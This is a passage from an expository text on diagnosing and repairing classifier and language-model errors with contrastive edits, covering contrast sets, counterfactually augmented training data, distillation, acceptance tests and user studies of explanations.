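Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT used nine and RoBERTa only six, although both were trained on the same data. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten in that data. A developer who had read only the training data would have wrongly concluded that both models used this pattern.

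On IMDB, Ravuru and Srivastava tested eight patterns based on sentiment words and found that BERT used none of them. The average probability fell by only 0.67 percentage points. This can be true even though "excellent" and "awful" are on MiCE's lists, because MiCE's edits were meant to change the answer, while Ravuru and Srivastava's had to keep the review's verdict. Under that constraint, removing one word of praise probably left others or put a new one in its place, and BERT can depend on praise in general without depending on any one word. The result also doesn't settle the question about ratings, which concerned a different classifier.

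In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the right answer. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else fixed and their program often removes several patterns from a text at once, so they treat Δp as an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

### Changing the right answer on purpose

The tests so far show whether the classifier reacts to something it should ignore. A developer who suspects that ratings outweigh the text should also run the opposite test, which is to rewrite a favourable review as an unfavourable one, leave "7/10" in place, and see whether the prediction changes.

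Contrast sets are a systematic way to test edits on many inputs. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner and colleagues had specialists write contrast sets for ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes. The specialists did not look at a model's answers while writing, because that would have steered their edits towards that model's quirks. Besides accuracy, Gardner and colleagues measured *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model answered the original item and all its edited versions correctly. The table shows four of the datasets.

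| Dataset and task | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: verdict of a film review | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM: for or against a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

The edited reviews were about as easy for people as the originals. Team members who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on original IMDb reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, while BERT's accuracy fell by almost ten points.

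A classifier that gives both versions of a review the same answer gets one of them right, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) uses pairs for this reason to test whether models can tell misogynistic language from text that mentions or condemns it. However, consistency also falls as a set grows, because one mistake makes the whole set count as wrong. NLVR2 has about two edits per item, so a model whose errors were unrelated would have a consistency of about 0.764 × 0.611² ≈ 29%. The actual figure is close to that, so the low consistency there isn't evidence of a weakness beyond the low accuracy.

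Gardner and colleagues recommend recording in advance what each edit changes. In a test about the order of events, a model was right on 66.5% of items after edits that changed the order in which events were mentioned, but on only 60.0% after edits that changed a word such as "before". They also warn that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't prove its absence, since nobody can write every possible variation. Even if the classifier correctly labels 50 unfavourable reviews ending in "7/10" as negative, it may still fail on those ending in "10/10".

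### Finding causes in a language model's answers

A language model's answers can vary between runs, so in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured how often an error occurred before and after each edit. Their program, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, most of which come from real conversations. A second language model picks out unexpected behaviour, suggests causes, and tests them with 5 to 15 edits. An independent judge then assesses how well the results support the explanation. One investigation costs about $1 to $2.

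In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script that contained this function:

> function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }

In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma incorrectly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11, because the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. When CHIVE renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't affect what the function does, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

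CHIVE also tried other names. "Upper" and "lower" triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. These results show that not every renaming helps, and they support the broader explanation that names suggesting a range cause Gemma to make arithmetic errors.

The 30 responses all involve one script, so they measure Gemma's error rate on that script well but can't show how it handles others. To find that out, a developer would have to rename the parameters in many different functions. CHIVE ran a limited test of this kind on another error, in which a model replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB. The error recurred in other MATLAB prompts that CHIVE tried, but never with R or JavaScript.

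Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having an effect if it moved the error rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved the rate by at most 15. The wide gap between these thresholds makes sense with 30 responses per prompt. If both prompts have a true error rate of 50%, their measured rates will differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time, but by at least 50 points only about twice in 10,000 comparisons.

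They also filtered out edits that changed several things at once and behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a heroine's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. They trust the measured results more than the explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong or incomplete. They still had to run the experiments, because three tools that read a model's activations did not help another model predict which edits would have an effect.

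### A paired test on unseen reviews

An invented test shows how these pieces fit together. The developer suspects that a low rating can outweigh a favourable text. They collect 200 favourable reviews that they have not used before, each with a rating between 7/10 and 10/10, all of which the classifier labels positive. Every review gets two separate edits:

- **Rating edit:** change the rating to "4/10".
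- **Control edit:** keep the rating but write it differently, for example "8 out of 10" instead of "8/10".

Both edits change the same place in the review. The control changes more words than the rating edit, so if it flips fewer answers, that can't be because it is a smaller edit.

A search-and-replace rule can make these edits reliably. For a less tangible cause, such as sarcasm, a language model may have to write them, and somebody has to check the results. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tests paper-reviewing programs using both edits meant to damage a paper's argument and harmless ones. People judged that 90.2% of the edits meant to damage the argument did so. When an edit fails to make the intended change, the suspected cause usually looks weaker than it is.

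Checking edits by machine is possible but discards many good ones. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) had two language models judge 529 edited restaurant reviews that human annotators had labeled correctly. Keeping only the edits that passed both judges removed 84% of the failed edits and half of the good ones. A developer can write more edits to replace those lost, but the reviews that pass may be simpler than the rest.

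Suppose the rating edit turns 38 of the 200 answers to "negative", the control edit turns 6, and 3 of the reviews flip under both:

| | Control flips the answer | Control does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rating edit flips the answer** | 3 | 35 | 38 |
| **Rating edit does not** | 3 | 159 | 162 |
| **Total** | 6 | 194 | 200 |

The three reviews that flipped under both edits may lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any change would tip them. Neither they nor the 159 that never flipped help to show which edit is stronger. *McNemar's test* therefore uses only the reviews on which the edits disagree, 35 in one direction and 3 in the other. If the two edits were equally strong, these 38 reviews should split about evenly. The test statistic is

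χ² = (35 − 3)² / (35 + 3) = 1,024 / 38 ≈ 26.9.

If the edits were equally strong, the value would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In an exact calculation that treats each of the 38 reviews as a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 3 would occur about once in 15 million trials.

This test shows whether the edits differ, but not by how much. With 20,000 reviews, even a difference of one percentage point could pass it. The developer should therefore report the flip rates, which are 19% for the rating edit and 3% for the control. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 22.

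These figures suggest that the rating influences the classifier's answers but is not the only thing that does. If the classifier relied on the rating alone, nearly all 200 answers should have flipped, but 162 stayed positive despite a rating of 4/10.

The result applies only to favourable reviews from the same source that contain a high rating and that this version of the classifier labels positive. It doesn't cover reviews without a rating, which may be the great majority, or unfavourable reviews with a high one. It also doesn't mean that ratings cause 19% of the classifier's errors, because few people praise a film and then give it 4/10, as the edited reviews do.

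To find out how many real errors come from ratings, the developer has to go back to the misclassified reviews that contain a misleading number, such as a critic's low score quoted in a favourable review. The developer then deletes that number from each review, reruns the classifier, and counts how many answers become right. As a control, the developer can delete a different number from the same reviews, where there is one.

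## Repairing the model or prompt and checking the repair

Once tests on many inputs support a suspected cause, the developer can choose a repair, because the cause determines which part of the system has to change. New training examples won't help if the recorded answer was wrong, and a clearer prompt won't help if the system retrieved an outdated document.

| Tested cause | Repair | Risk |
|---|---|---|
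| The gold label is wrong. | Correct it and look for the same mistake in the training data. | Retraining a predictor that was right all along. |
| The prompt is ambiguous. | State what the answer should depend on. | The new wording affects every input. |
| A retrieved document is outdated or irrelevant. | Update or remove it, or change the search. | Other questions may need that document. |
| The predictor relies on a shortcut. | Add training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. | The predictor may learn a new shortcut or start ignoring useful evidence. |
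| The predictor is weak on a recognisable kind of input. | Send those inputs to a person. | The rule for recognising them will miss some and send others unnecessarily. |

Hiding parts of a prompt, as PCE-1 does, might show that a language model calls mixed reviews negative because the instruction says "label any criticism". Changing the instruction to ask for the writer's overall verdict may then fix the error without any training.

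Sending cases to a person can be expensive if the system can't recognise them precisely. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 reviews a classifier receives each day quote someone else's score, and it gets only 41% of those 200 right. Having people read all 200 would prevent about 118 errors, if the readers make none themselves. But a program that searches for "/10" would also send them every review that contains the writer's own score, perhaps 1,500 a day.

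### Why editing the input is not a repair

Take an invented classifier that treats any score in a film review as the writer's own. It answers "negative" for this review:

> The critics gave this 4/10. I laughed from start to finish.

Changing "4/10" to "9/10" in the review produces the right answer. This helps diagnose the fault but doesn't remove it, because the classifier hasn't changed and will make the same mistake on the next review of this kind.

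The developer also can't build the search for such edits into the system, because the search requires the right answer in advance, and a system that already had it would not need the classifier. A search that aimed for "positive" on every review would also overturn correct "negative" answers. In Ross and colleagues' tests, MiCE changed the answer for every IMDB review.

A fixed rule, such as deleting every score before classification, counts as a repair because it applies to every review and doesn't require knowing the right answer. It may still be a bad repair, since some reviews contain little besides the writer's score.

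*Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem with language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. ("Counterfactual" here refers to actions revised with hindsight, not to contrastive edits.) A hint drawn from past experience helped produce better actions, but it would not be available later, so the agents had to learn to act well without it. Agents trained on those actions with the hint removed solved a larger share of tasks at least once in 128 attempts than agents trained with the hint left in.

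### Training on both versions of a text

A developer can train the predictor on *counterfactually augmented data*, which combines original examples with versions that people have minimally edited so that the right answer changes, as in a contrast set.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Workers took about five minutes per revision and earned $0.65 for each. The researchers read every revised review and rejected about 2%. Some workers inserted "predictable" before a noun, some added sarcastic quotation marks, and one changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10".

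Training on both versions can remove a shortcut that nobody has identified. Let y be the label, +1 for positive and −1 for negative, and let u be 1 if the review contains the word "horror" and 0 otherwise. The editor reverses the verdict but has no reason to touch "horror", so u is the same in both versions. Over the pair, the link between the word and the label adds up to

y·u + (−y)·u = 0.

Kaushik and colleagues found that linear classifiers had learned "horror" as a sign of an unfavourable review and "romantic" as a sign of a favourable one. Once the training data included both the original and edited versions of each review, "horror" appeared equally often with each label, and neither word predicted the verdict.

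The next table compares training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revisions. The last three columns show accuracy on other kinds of text.

| Model and training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| Linear, both versions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
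| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, both versions | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

The large gains on revised reviews are the least convincing, because the same workers followed the same instructions to write the training and test revisions. A separate BERT classifier told revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the revisions have a recognisable style. BERT's gains of about four to five points on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence that it learned something general. The training also lowered BERT's score on ordinary film reviews by 1.7 points.

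### Why later results were less encouraging

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers write four revisions of each of about 1,700 sentence pairs from SNLI, the dataset for judging entailment, for a total of 8,300 pairs including the originals. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on this set and on equally large samples of ordinary SNLI pairs, then tested it on MNLI, whose sentences come from more varied sources.

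Training on the edited data worked no better than training on the ordinary data, though it did work better than training on the 1,700 original pairs alone. Since other research had found that writing a new pair takes about as long as editing one, Huang and colleagues saw no clear reason to collect edits. They point out that edited texts repeat most of the original wording. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

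The model trained on edited data did worse on one test than a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test added "and false is not true" to sentences, which doesn't materially change their meaning but introduces "not", a word that often accompanies contradictions in SNLI.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain these results with an example. A premise describes a woman next to her two children, who are eating pizza. The hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." Changing "eating" to "drinking" turns entailment into contradiction, and so would changing "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number stays the same in each pair. Its link with the label then cancels out, as it did for "horror", and the model learns to ignore the number even though it matters.

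Joshi and He worked out when training on edited examples does more harm than good in a simple linear model. They assumed that misleading features were as strong as the genuine ones, measuring a feature's strength by how far apart its averages are for the two labels. If the edited features make up less than about 77% of the genuine features' total squared strength, the model ends up further from the ideal than one trained without edits.

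They then tested the idea with RoBERTa. Each training set had either 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs or 700 pairs and 700 edits of a single type. The columns show accuracy on different types of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
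| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by more than four points but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements hurt accuracy less, probably because this category covers many kinds of change. When Joshi and He added more types of edits without increasing the number of examples, accuracy on MNLI rose.

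Even with all types included, the edits helped only while the training set was smaller than about 2,000 examples. On MNLI, adding edited data raised BERT's score from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered the score of RoBERTa, a stronger model, from 73.8% to 70.0%. The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut, predicting contradiction from words like "not" or "no", because people often add these words to create a contradiction. On MNLI pairs that contained such a word but were not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

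Adding contrastive edits to a large training set improves accuracy only slightly. In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) added human edits to the full IMDB and SNLI datasets. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.4% on a contrast set of film reviews and from 88.5% to 89.1% on Yelp, but fell from 64.6% to 64.2% on half of MNLI. The Yelp and MNLI changes are no larger than the variation between training runs.

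These studies tested whether edits improve a model in general. A developer who has already tested a cause has a narrower aim. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert editors might target a known shortcut, though they did not test this. Their results are still a reason to vary the edits and to train a comparison model on the same number of new ordinary examples.

### The labelling trap

An automatic editor is cheaper than crowd workers, and each edit comes with a label, the contrast label that the editor was targeting. But an edit may change the predictor's answer without changing the right answer. If the developer then trains the predictor on its new answer, the training reinforces the mistake.

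The classifier that confuses the critics' score with the writer's shows how this happens. The table gives four versions of the review.

| Critics' score | Writer | Right answer | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | laughed | positive | positive |
| 4/10 | laughed | positive | negative |
| 9/10 | yawned | negative | positive |
| 4/10 | yawned | negative | negative |

Suppose an editing program starts from the first version and has to change the classifier's answer to "negative". Changing the score to 4/10 does this, so the program saves the second version with the label "negative". That label is wrong, because the writer still laughed. The program also tries "yawned" but rejects it because the classifier still answers "positive", even though that example would have taught the classifier the most.

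If the developer trains on all four versions with the classifier's answers as labels, the score predicts every label and the writer's reaction predicts none, so training reinforces the shortcut. Labeling the same texts with the right answers corrects it, because only the reaction then predicts the labels.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) recognised part of this problem in *AutoCAD*. Their program uses a classifier's gradients to choose which words to replace, and they note that the classifier may have learned the same shortcuts as the model they want to improve. They therefore edit only texts that it labels correctly, assuming that it more often relies on the right words there. They report better accuracy on other datasets, similar to what human edits achieve. But the program also keeps an edit only if the classifier gives it the intended label, so it would still reject "yawned" in the example.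 It would also skip the misclassified reviews that a developer most wants to fix.

Treviso and colleagues' program, CREST, fills gaps in much the same way as MiCE. A separate classifier gave the intended label to 75.8% of its edited film reviews, compared with 93.4% of the human edits. Discarding edits to which CREST's own predictor did not give the intended label raised the share to 86.4%. However, a model trained on the remaining edits was 88.0% accurate on Yelp, compared with 89.1% for one trained on the unfiltered edits. The difference is within the variation between runs, but it gives no reason to think filtering helped.

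Blind labelling by a person is safer, but where it costs too much, the developer can use an automatic method after checking it against human labels. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) does this for fact-checking. When evidence has been removed from an example and several models agree that too little remains, the example gets a label such as "not enough information". A comparison with human annotations had shown that the models were usually right when they agreed. Training on these examples teaches a model to notice when evidence it needs is missing. The training data also includes examples with an irrelevant sentence added to the evidence, which keep their original label so that the model learns to ignore changes that don't matter.

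### Copying a model with counterfactuals

In *distillation*, a small model, the student, learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher, so the teacher's answer is the intended label. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a minimal edit of each training text and checked that the edit changed the teacher's answer. They then trained the student on both the original and edited texts.

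Edited texts can be especially informative because they tend to lie near the teacher's decision boundary. If p is the teacher's probability for one of two answers, then in logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, the information that a text gives about the teacher's weights is proportional to

p(1 − p).

The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.03 at p = 0.97, so one text on the boundary can be more useful than eight clear-cut ones. However, GPT-4o's edits may land well past the boundary, and Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that prompting doesn't guarantee the closest edit.

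In the main tests, the teacher was a DeBERTa model with 100 million parameters, and the student was a version with 44 million. Each cell shows the student's accuracy after ordinary distillation, then its accuracy when edits replaced half of the original texts. All figures are averages of five runs.

| Task | 8 texts | 64 texts | 512 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 71.4%; 83.5% | 89.6%; 89.9% | 91.7%; 91.3% |
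| SST-2 film-review sentences | 61.7%; 71.9% | 82.0%; 82.7% | 89.9%; 89.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 67.1%; 75.8% | 78.9%; 81.2% | 84.6%; 86.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 71.4%; 74.0% | 87.8%; 87.4% | 91.6%; 91.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 58.0%; 62.9% | 69.0%; 75.4% | 80.2%; 78.4% |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 69.3%; 73.9% | 74.7%; 76.9% | 77.1%; 79.1% |

The edits helped most with eight texts. With 512 texts, they changed accuracy by at most two points and lowered it on four of the six tasks. Results were similarly mixed for a Qwen2.5 student with 0.5 billion parameters. The edits raised its accuracy on the grammar task from 65.4% to 71.1% with 64 texts, but lowered it on Amazon reviews from 86.2% to 83.5% with 512.

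The comparison student models trained only on real texts, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4o's writing rather than from the flips. A fairer comparison would give them reviews that GPT-4o wrote from scratch.

Hamman and colleagues warn that a student model may inherit the teacher's errors and biases. If the teacher confuses the critics' score with the writer's, training the student on edits that change the score will teach it the same confusion. A developer should therefore repair the teacher before distilling it.

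### An acceptance test for the repair

Before changing anything, the developer should collect five sets of test cases and record the predictor's answers to them. For the classifier that misreads scores, these could be:

1. **The original case:** the review that revealed the error.
2. **Paraphrases:** the same review in different words, with the critics' score still in it.
3. **Unseen cases with the same feature:** other reviews that quote someone else's score.
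4. **Cases where the feature should matter:** reviews such as "Saw this on Friday. 3/10", where the writer's own score decides the answer.
5. **A general regression set:** a random sample of the reviews that the classifier normally receives, to check whether the repair has broken anything that worked before.

Suppose the developer compares two repairs. Repair A adds 500 training reviews in which a quoted score contradicts the writer's verdict. Repair B adds 250 reviews of that kind and 250 in which the writer's own score determines the correct answer. The table shows how many answers are right.

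| Test set | Reviews | Before | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrases | 20 | 3 | 19 | 18 |
| Unseen, someone else's score | 100 | 41 | 90 | 84 |
| Writer's own score decides | 100 | 95 | 58 | 93 |
| General regression set | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,842 | 1,898 |

Repair A looks at least as good as repair B on the first three sets, but the fourth shows that repair A has taught the classifier to ignore scores altogether. On the regression set, repair A corrected 22 wrong answers and broke 80 right ones. McNemar's test gives (80 − 22)² / (80 + 22) ≈ 33, far above the usual cut-off of 3.84. Because the regression set is a random sample that includes the usual share of reviews with quoted scores, its results suggest that repair A would cause about 290 extra errors in every 10,000 reviews.

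Repair B corrected 30 answers on the regression set and broke 32. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, but that doesn't prove the repair is harmless. The estimated change in accuracy is −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to +0.7. If the developer had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to one point, repair B would pass. If the limit were half a point, the developer would need to test the repair on more reviews.

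The unseen cases must not overlap with the training data. If one version of a review is in the training set and an edited version is in the test set, the classifier may do well only because it has seen most of the words before. Some test cases should also be real, unedited reviews, since a model can learn the style of edited ones. If the developer studies the failures in a test set and writes new training examples to fix them, that set no longer measures performance on unseen cases and needs replacing.

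For a language model, the developer has to run each case several times before and after the repair and compare the error rates. A prompt change needs the full test as much as retraining does. An instruction to "ignore scores given by other people" could correct the model's answer on the original review but also lead it to disregard the writer's own score.

The developer can also repeat the edits that established the cause. In the repaired classifier, changing the critics' score should flip the answer no more often than a control edit does, while changing the writer's own score should still affect it. Searching the original review again is less useful, because the search will usually find some other edit that produces "negative", whether or not the repair worked.

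## Whether contrastive edits help people debug

Contrastive edits help with debugging if developers who have them find or repair more faults, or work faster, than developers who don't. Most studies with human participants measure something else. They look at one or more of four outcomes:

- **Approval:** people call the explanation clear, useful or convincing.
- **Prediction:** people can tell how the model will answer new inputs.
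- **Bug finding:** people identify a real fault in the model.
- **Repair:** people change the model or prompt so that the fault disappears and nothing else breaks.

Success on one outcome doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, a developer who knows that a classifier labels every review containing "4/10" as negative can predict its answers to those reviews, but may not know how to retrain it.

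### What people think of the edits

Approval is the easiest outcome to measure, as in the ratings that three people gave iFlip's edits. Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, also asked whether edits helped people judge a model's answers. The participants were three software engineers and research scientists at Facebook, where models check proposed changes to the company's software and issue warnings, for example that a change may slow it down. Like MiCE, the editor masks and refills small parts of its input, here to make the warning disappear. In one illustration, a programmer had replaced "genStoreHandle" with "genHandle". The warning disappeared when the editor changed "genHandle" to "genSimple", so "genHandle" had probably triggered it.

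The participants found the edits useful in 83% of cases and could tell correct warnings from false ones in 86%. The 86% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have been right from the code alone. They were also deciding whether to believe a model, which is a different task from fixing it. In earlier interviews, three engineers had complained about edits that changed widely separated parts of the code. Edits to long texts may have the same problem.

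People can also find explanations more helpful when the model was right. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) used similar examples, rather than edits, as explanations. Their average helpfulness ratings were 4.33 to 4.42 for correct answers and 3.11 to 3.27 for wrong ones. An average based mostly on correct answers may therefore overstate how helpful people find explanations of errors.

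### Predicting a model's answers

The team that built Errudite later tested prediction in *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021). They trained an editor, also called Polyjuice, on 186,451 sentence pairs covering eight kinds of change. A user can request a kind of change and mark where it should go, or leave both to the program. Polyjuice discards an edit if GPT-2 gives it a much lower probability than the original.

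Because Polyjuice doesn't run the predictor, someone has to select the useful edits afterwards. For explanations, Wu and colleagues selected surprising edits. They used SHAP to estimate how much each word had contributed to the predictor's answer. Then they picked edits that changed the answer a lot despite altering low-scoring words, and edits that barely changed it despite altering high-scoring words. Only the first kind can be contrastive, because a contrastive edit has to change the answer.

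The predictor judged whether two questions were duplicates. It was 98.2% confident that "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" duplicated a question about helping a friend with serious depression.

Replacing "friend" with "woman" in the quoted question changed the answer to "not duplicate", although "friend" had a low score. Replacing "help" with "find" left the answer at "duplicate", although finding a depressed friend is not the same as helping one.

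Thirteen graduate students with experience of model explanations took part. For each pair of questions, they saw the predictor's answer and the SHAP scores, then wrote up to ten edits (six on average) and saw the predictor's answer to each. Finally, they predicted its answers to six new edits: two random and two surprising ones from Polyjuice, and two that other graduate students had written to be surprising. They were wrong on 45% of Polyjuice's surprising edits, compared with about half if they had guessed.

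The participants mostly tested words they already had reason to suspect. In 84% of their own edits, they changed words whose scores were in the top 15%. One participant replaced "help" with "play with", saw the answer change to "not duplicate", and wrongly expected "find" to have the same effect.

These mistakes reveal gaps in what the participants had learned from the SHAP scores and their own edits, but they don't show that Polyjuice's edits would have filled those gaps, because the participants saw them only as test questions. To measure a benefit, Wu and colleagues would have had to show the edits to one group and compare its predictions on other inputs with those of a group that had not seen them. The 45% also partly reflects how the edits were selected, which favoured ones that contradicted the SHAP scores participants had just studied.

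A surprising answer is not always a bug. Questions about helping a woman and helping a friend are arguably different, so "not duplicate" may be correct. The answer to the "find" edit is a clearer mistake, but no one in the experiment had to recognise it as one, explain it or repair it, so the experiment provides no evidence of faster debugging.

Wu and colleagues themselves used Polyjuice to find a fault in a model that judges entailment. They generated negated versions of hypotheses that the model had correctly labelled "neutral". Adding "not" changed the label to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, while replacing a word such as "the" with "no" did so 92.8% of the time. Some of the new labels may have been right, but many were not. This shows that specialists can use the tool to find a fault, but not whether they would find it sooner than with other methods.

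A larger experiment also suggests that people can try many edits without learning to predict a model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) recruited 173 crowd workers to study classifiers that label hotel reviews genuine or fake. For each of 30 reviews, a worker guessed the classifier's answer and then had three minutes to change it by editing the text, without altering the experience the review described. The classifier's answer and confidence updated as the worker typed. Some groups also saw explanations during the 20 practice reviews, but nobody saw any during the ten test reviews.

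Workers saw the classifier's answers to about 225 different texts on average. Yet those who worked with BERT and saw no explanations guessed its answers correctly only 57.1% of the time, and none of the explanations clearly improved workers' accuracy. The accuracy figure includes guesses from the start of the session, so it may not reflect everything they learned by the end. Every group could edit the reviews, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of editing.

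The explanations did affect how often workers could change BERT's answer on the test reviews. Without explanations, workers succeeded 12.4% of the time. The rate was 7.7% for those who had seen highlights from LIME, a method that estimates each word's influence on a single prediction, but the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. The rate was 31.6% for workers who had seen highlights and a list of 40 words that BERT generally associated with genuine or fake reviews. Arora and colleagues made the list by training a simple linear model to imitate BERT. A developer may likewise learn more from a list of words that many edits change than from any one edit, but this experiment did not test that.

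### Writing rules or reviewing them

Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to measuring bug finding in the user experiments for their search-and-replace rules. The experiments used a model that answers questions about images and a sentiment classifier for film reviews.

In the first test, crowd workers tried to reword single texts so that the model's right answer became wrong while the meaning stayed the same. They had ten attempts per text and saw the model's answer after each one. They succeeded with 34% of the image questions and 25% of the reviews. The program alone did about as well, at 36% and 26%. Workers who chose from the program's five best suggestions did better than either, at 45% and 33%.

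In the main experiment, the 26 students, graduates and professors wrote their own rules before reviewing the program's. They tried to make as many right answers wrong as possible without changing the meaning, and could see at once how many answers each rule affected. Each person submitted up to ten rules per task, then reviewed 20 generated rules, of which only the first ten they accepted counted.

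| | Questions about images | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers made wrong by participants' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Right answers made wrong by generated rules they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Right answers made wrong by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing generated rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The accepted rules exposed three to five times as many mistakes as the participants' own rules, and took less of the participants' time. Adding the participants' rules increased the total only slightly. This is good evidence that reviewing generated rules is an efficient way to find cases where a model is oversensitive to wording.

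The time comparison is less reliable. All participants wrote rules before reviewing any, so they already knew the task and the model when they started reviewing. The times also leave out how long it took to generate the rules. And the participants looked for any weakness, whereas a developer with a particular wrong answer needs to know what caused it.

Ribeiro and colleagues then repaired the models themselves. They altered the training data using the rules that at least 20 participants had accepted, and retrained each model on the original and altered examples. On examples answered correctly before these rules altered them, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for the image questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for the film reviews. Accuracy on unaltered examples barely changed. The rules can lead to a successful repair, but no participant carried one out, and the researchers did not try a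 repair without the rules for comparison.

### Written explanations and false confidence

Language models can also explain their answers in sentences, and researchers use edited questions to test these explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such test, called *counterfactual simulatability*. If a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that penguins can't, the explanation has misled the reader.

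Let C be the set of new questions for which the explanation implies an answer. For each question q in C, let h(q) be the answer that a person infers and f(q) the model's actual answer. Then

precision = (number of questions in C where h(q) = f(q)) / (number of questions in C).

Crowd workers judged yes-or-no questions that require several facts. GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77%, and GPT-4's had 81% to 84%. When the researchers forced models to defend answers they had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect bad explanations.

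Other workers rated how plausible the explanations were, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The ratings therefore did not indicate which explanations would help people predict the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether higher precision makes debugging more efficient.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured how much GPT-4's explanations help people predict its answers. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 altered questions, that is a gain of 14 correct predictions, which could be due to chance.

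Volunteers' accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers varied with how the question was altered. When the altered question included an extra fact, accuracy rose from 76% without the explanation to 82% with it. When it reversed an assumption, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, which was still worse than guessing. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

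Hong and Roth also ran the test with language models in place of people. Explanations from several models raised accuracy by an average of about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. Replacing human participants with language models could therefore greatly exaggerate how much explanations help people. The benefit also depends on the type of task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

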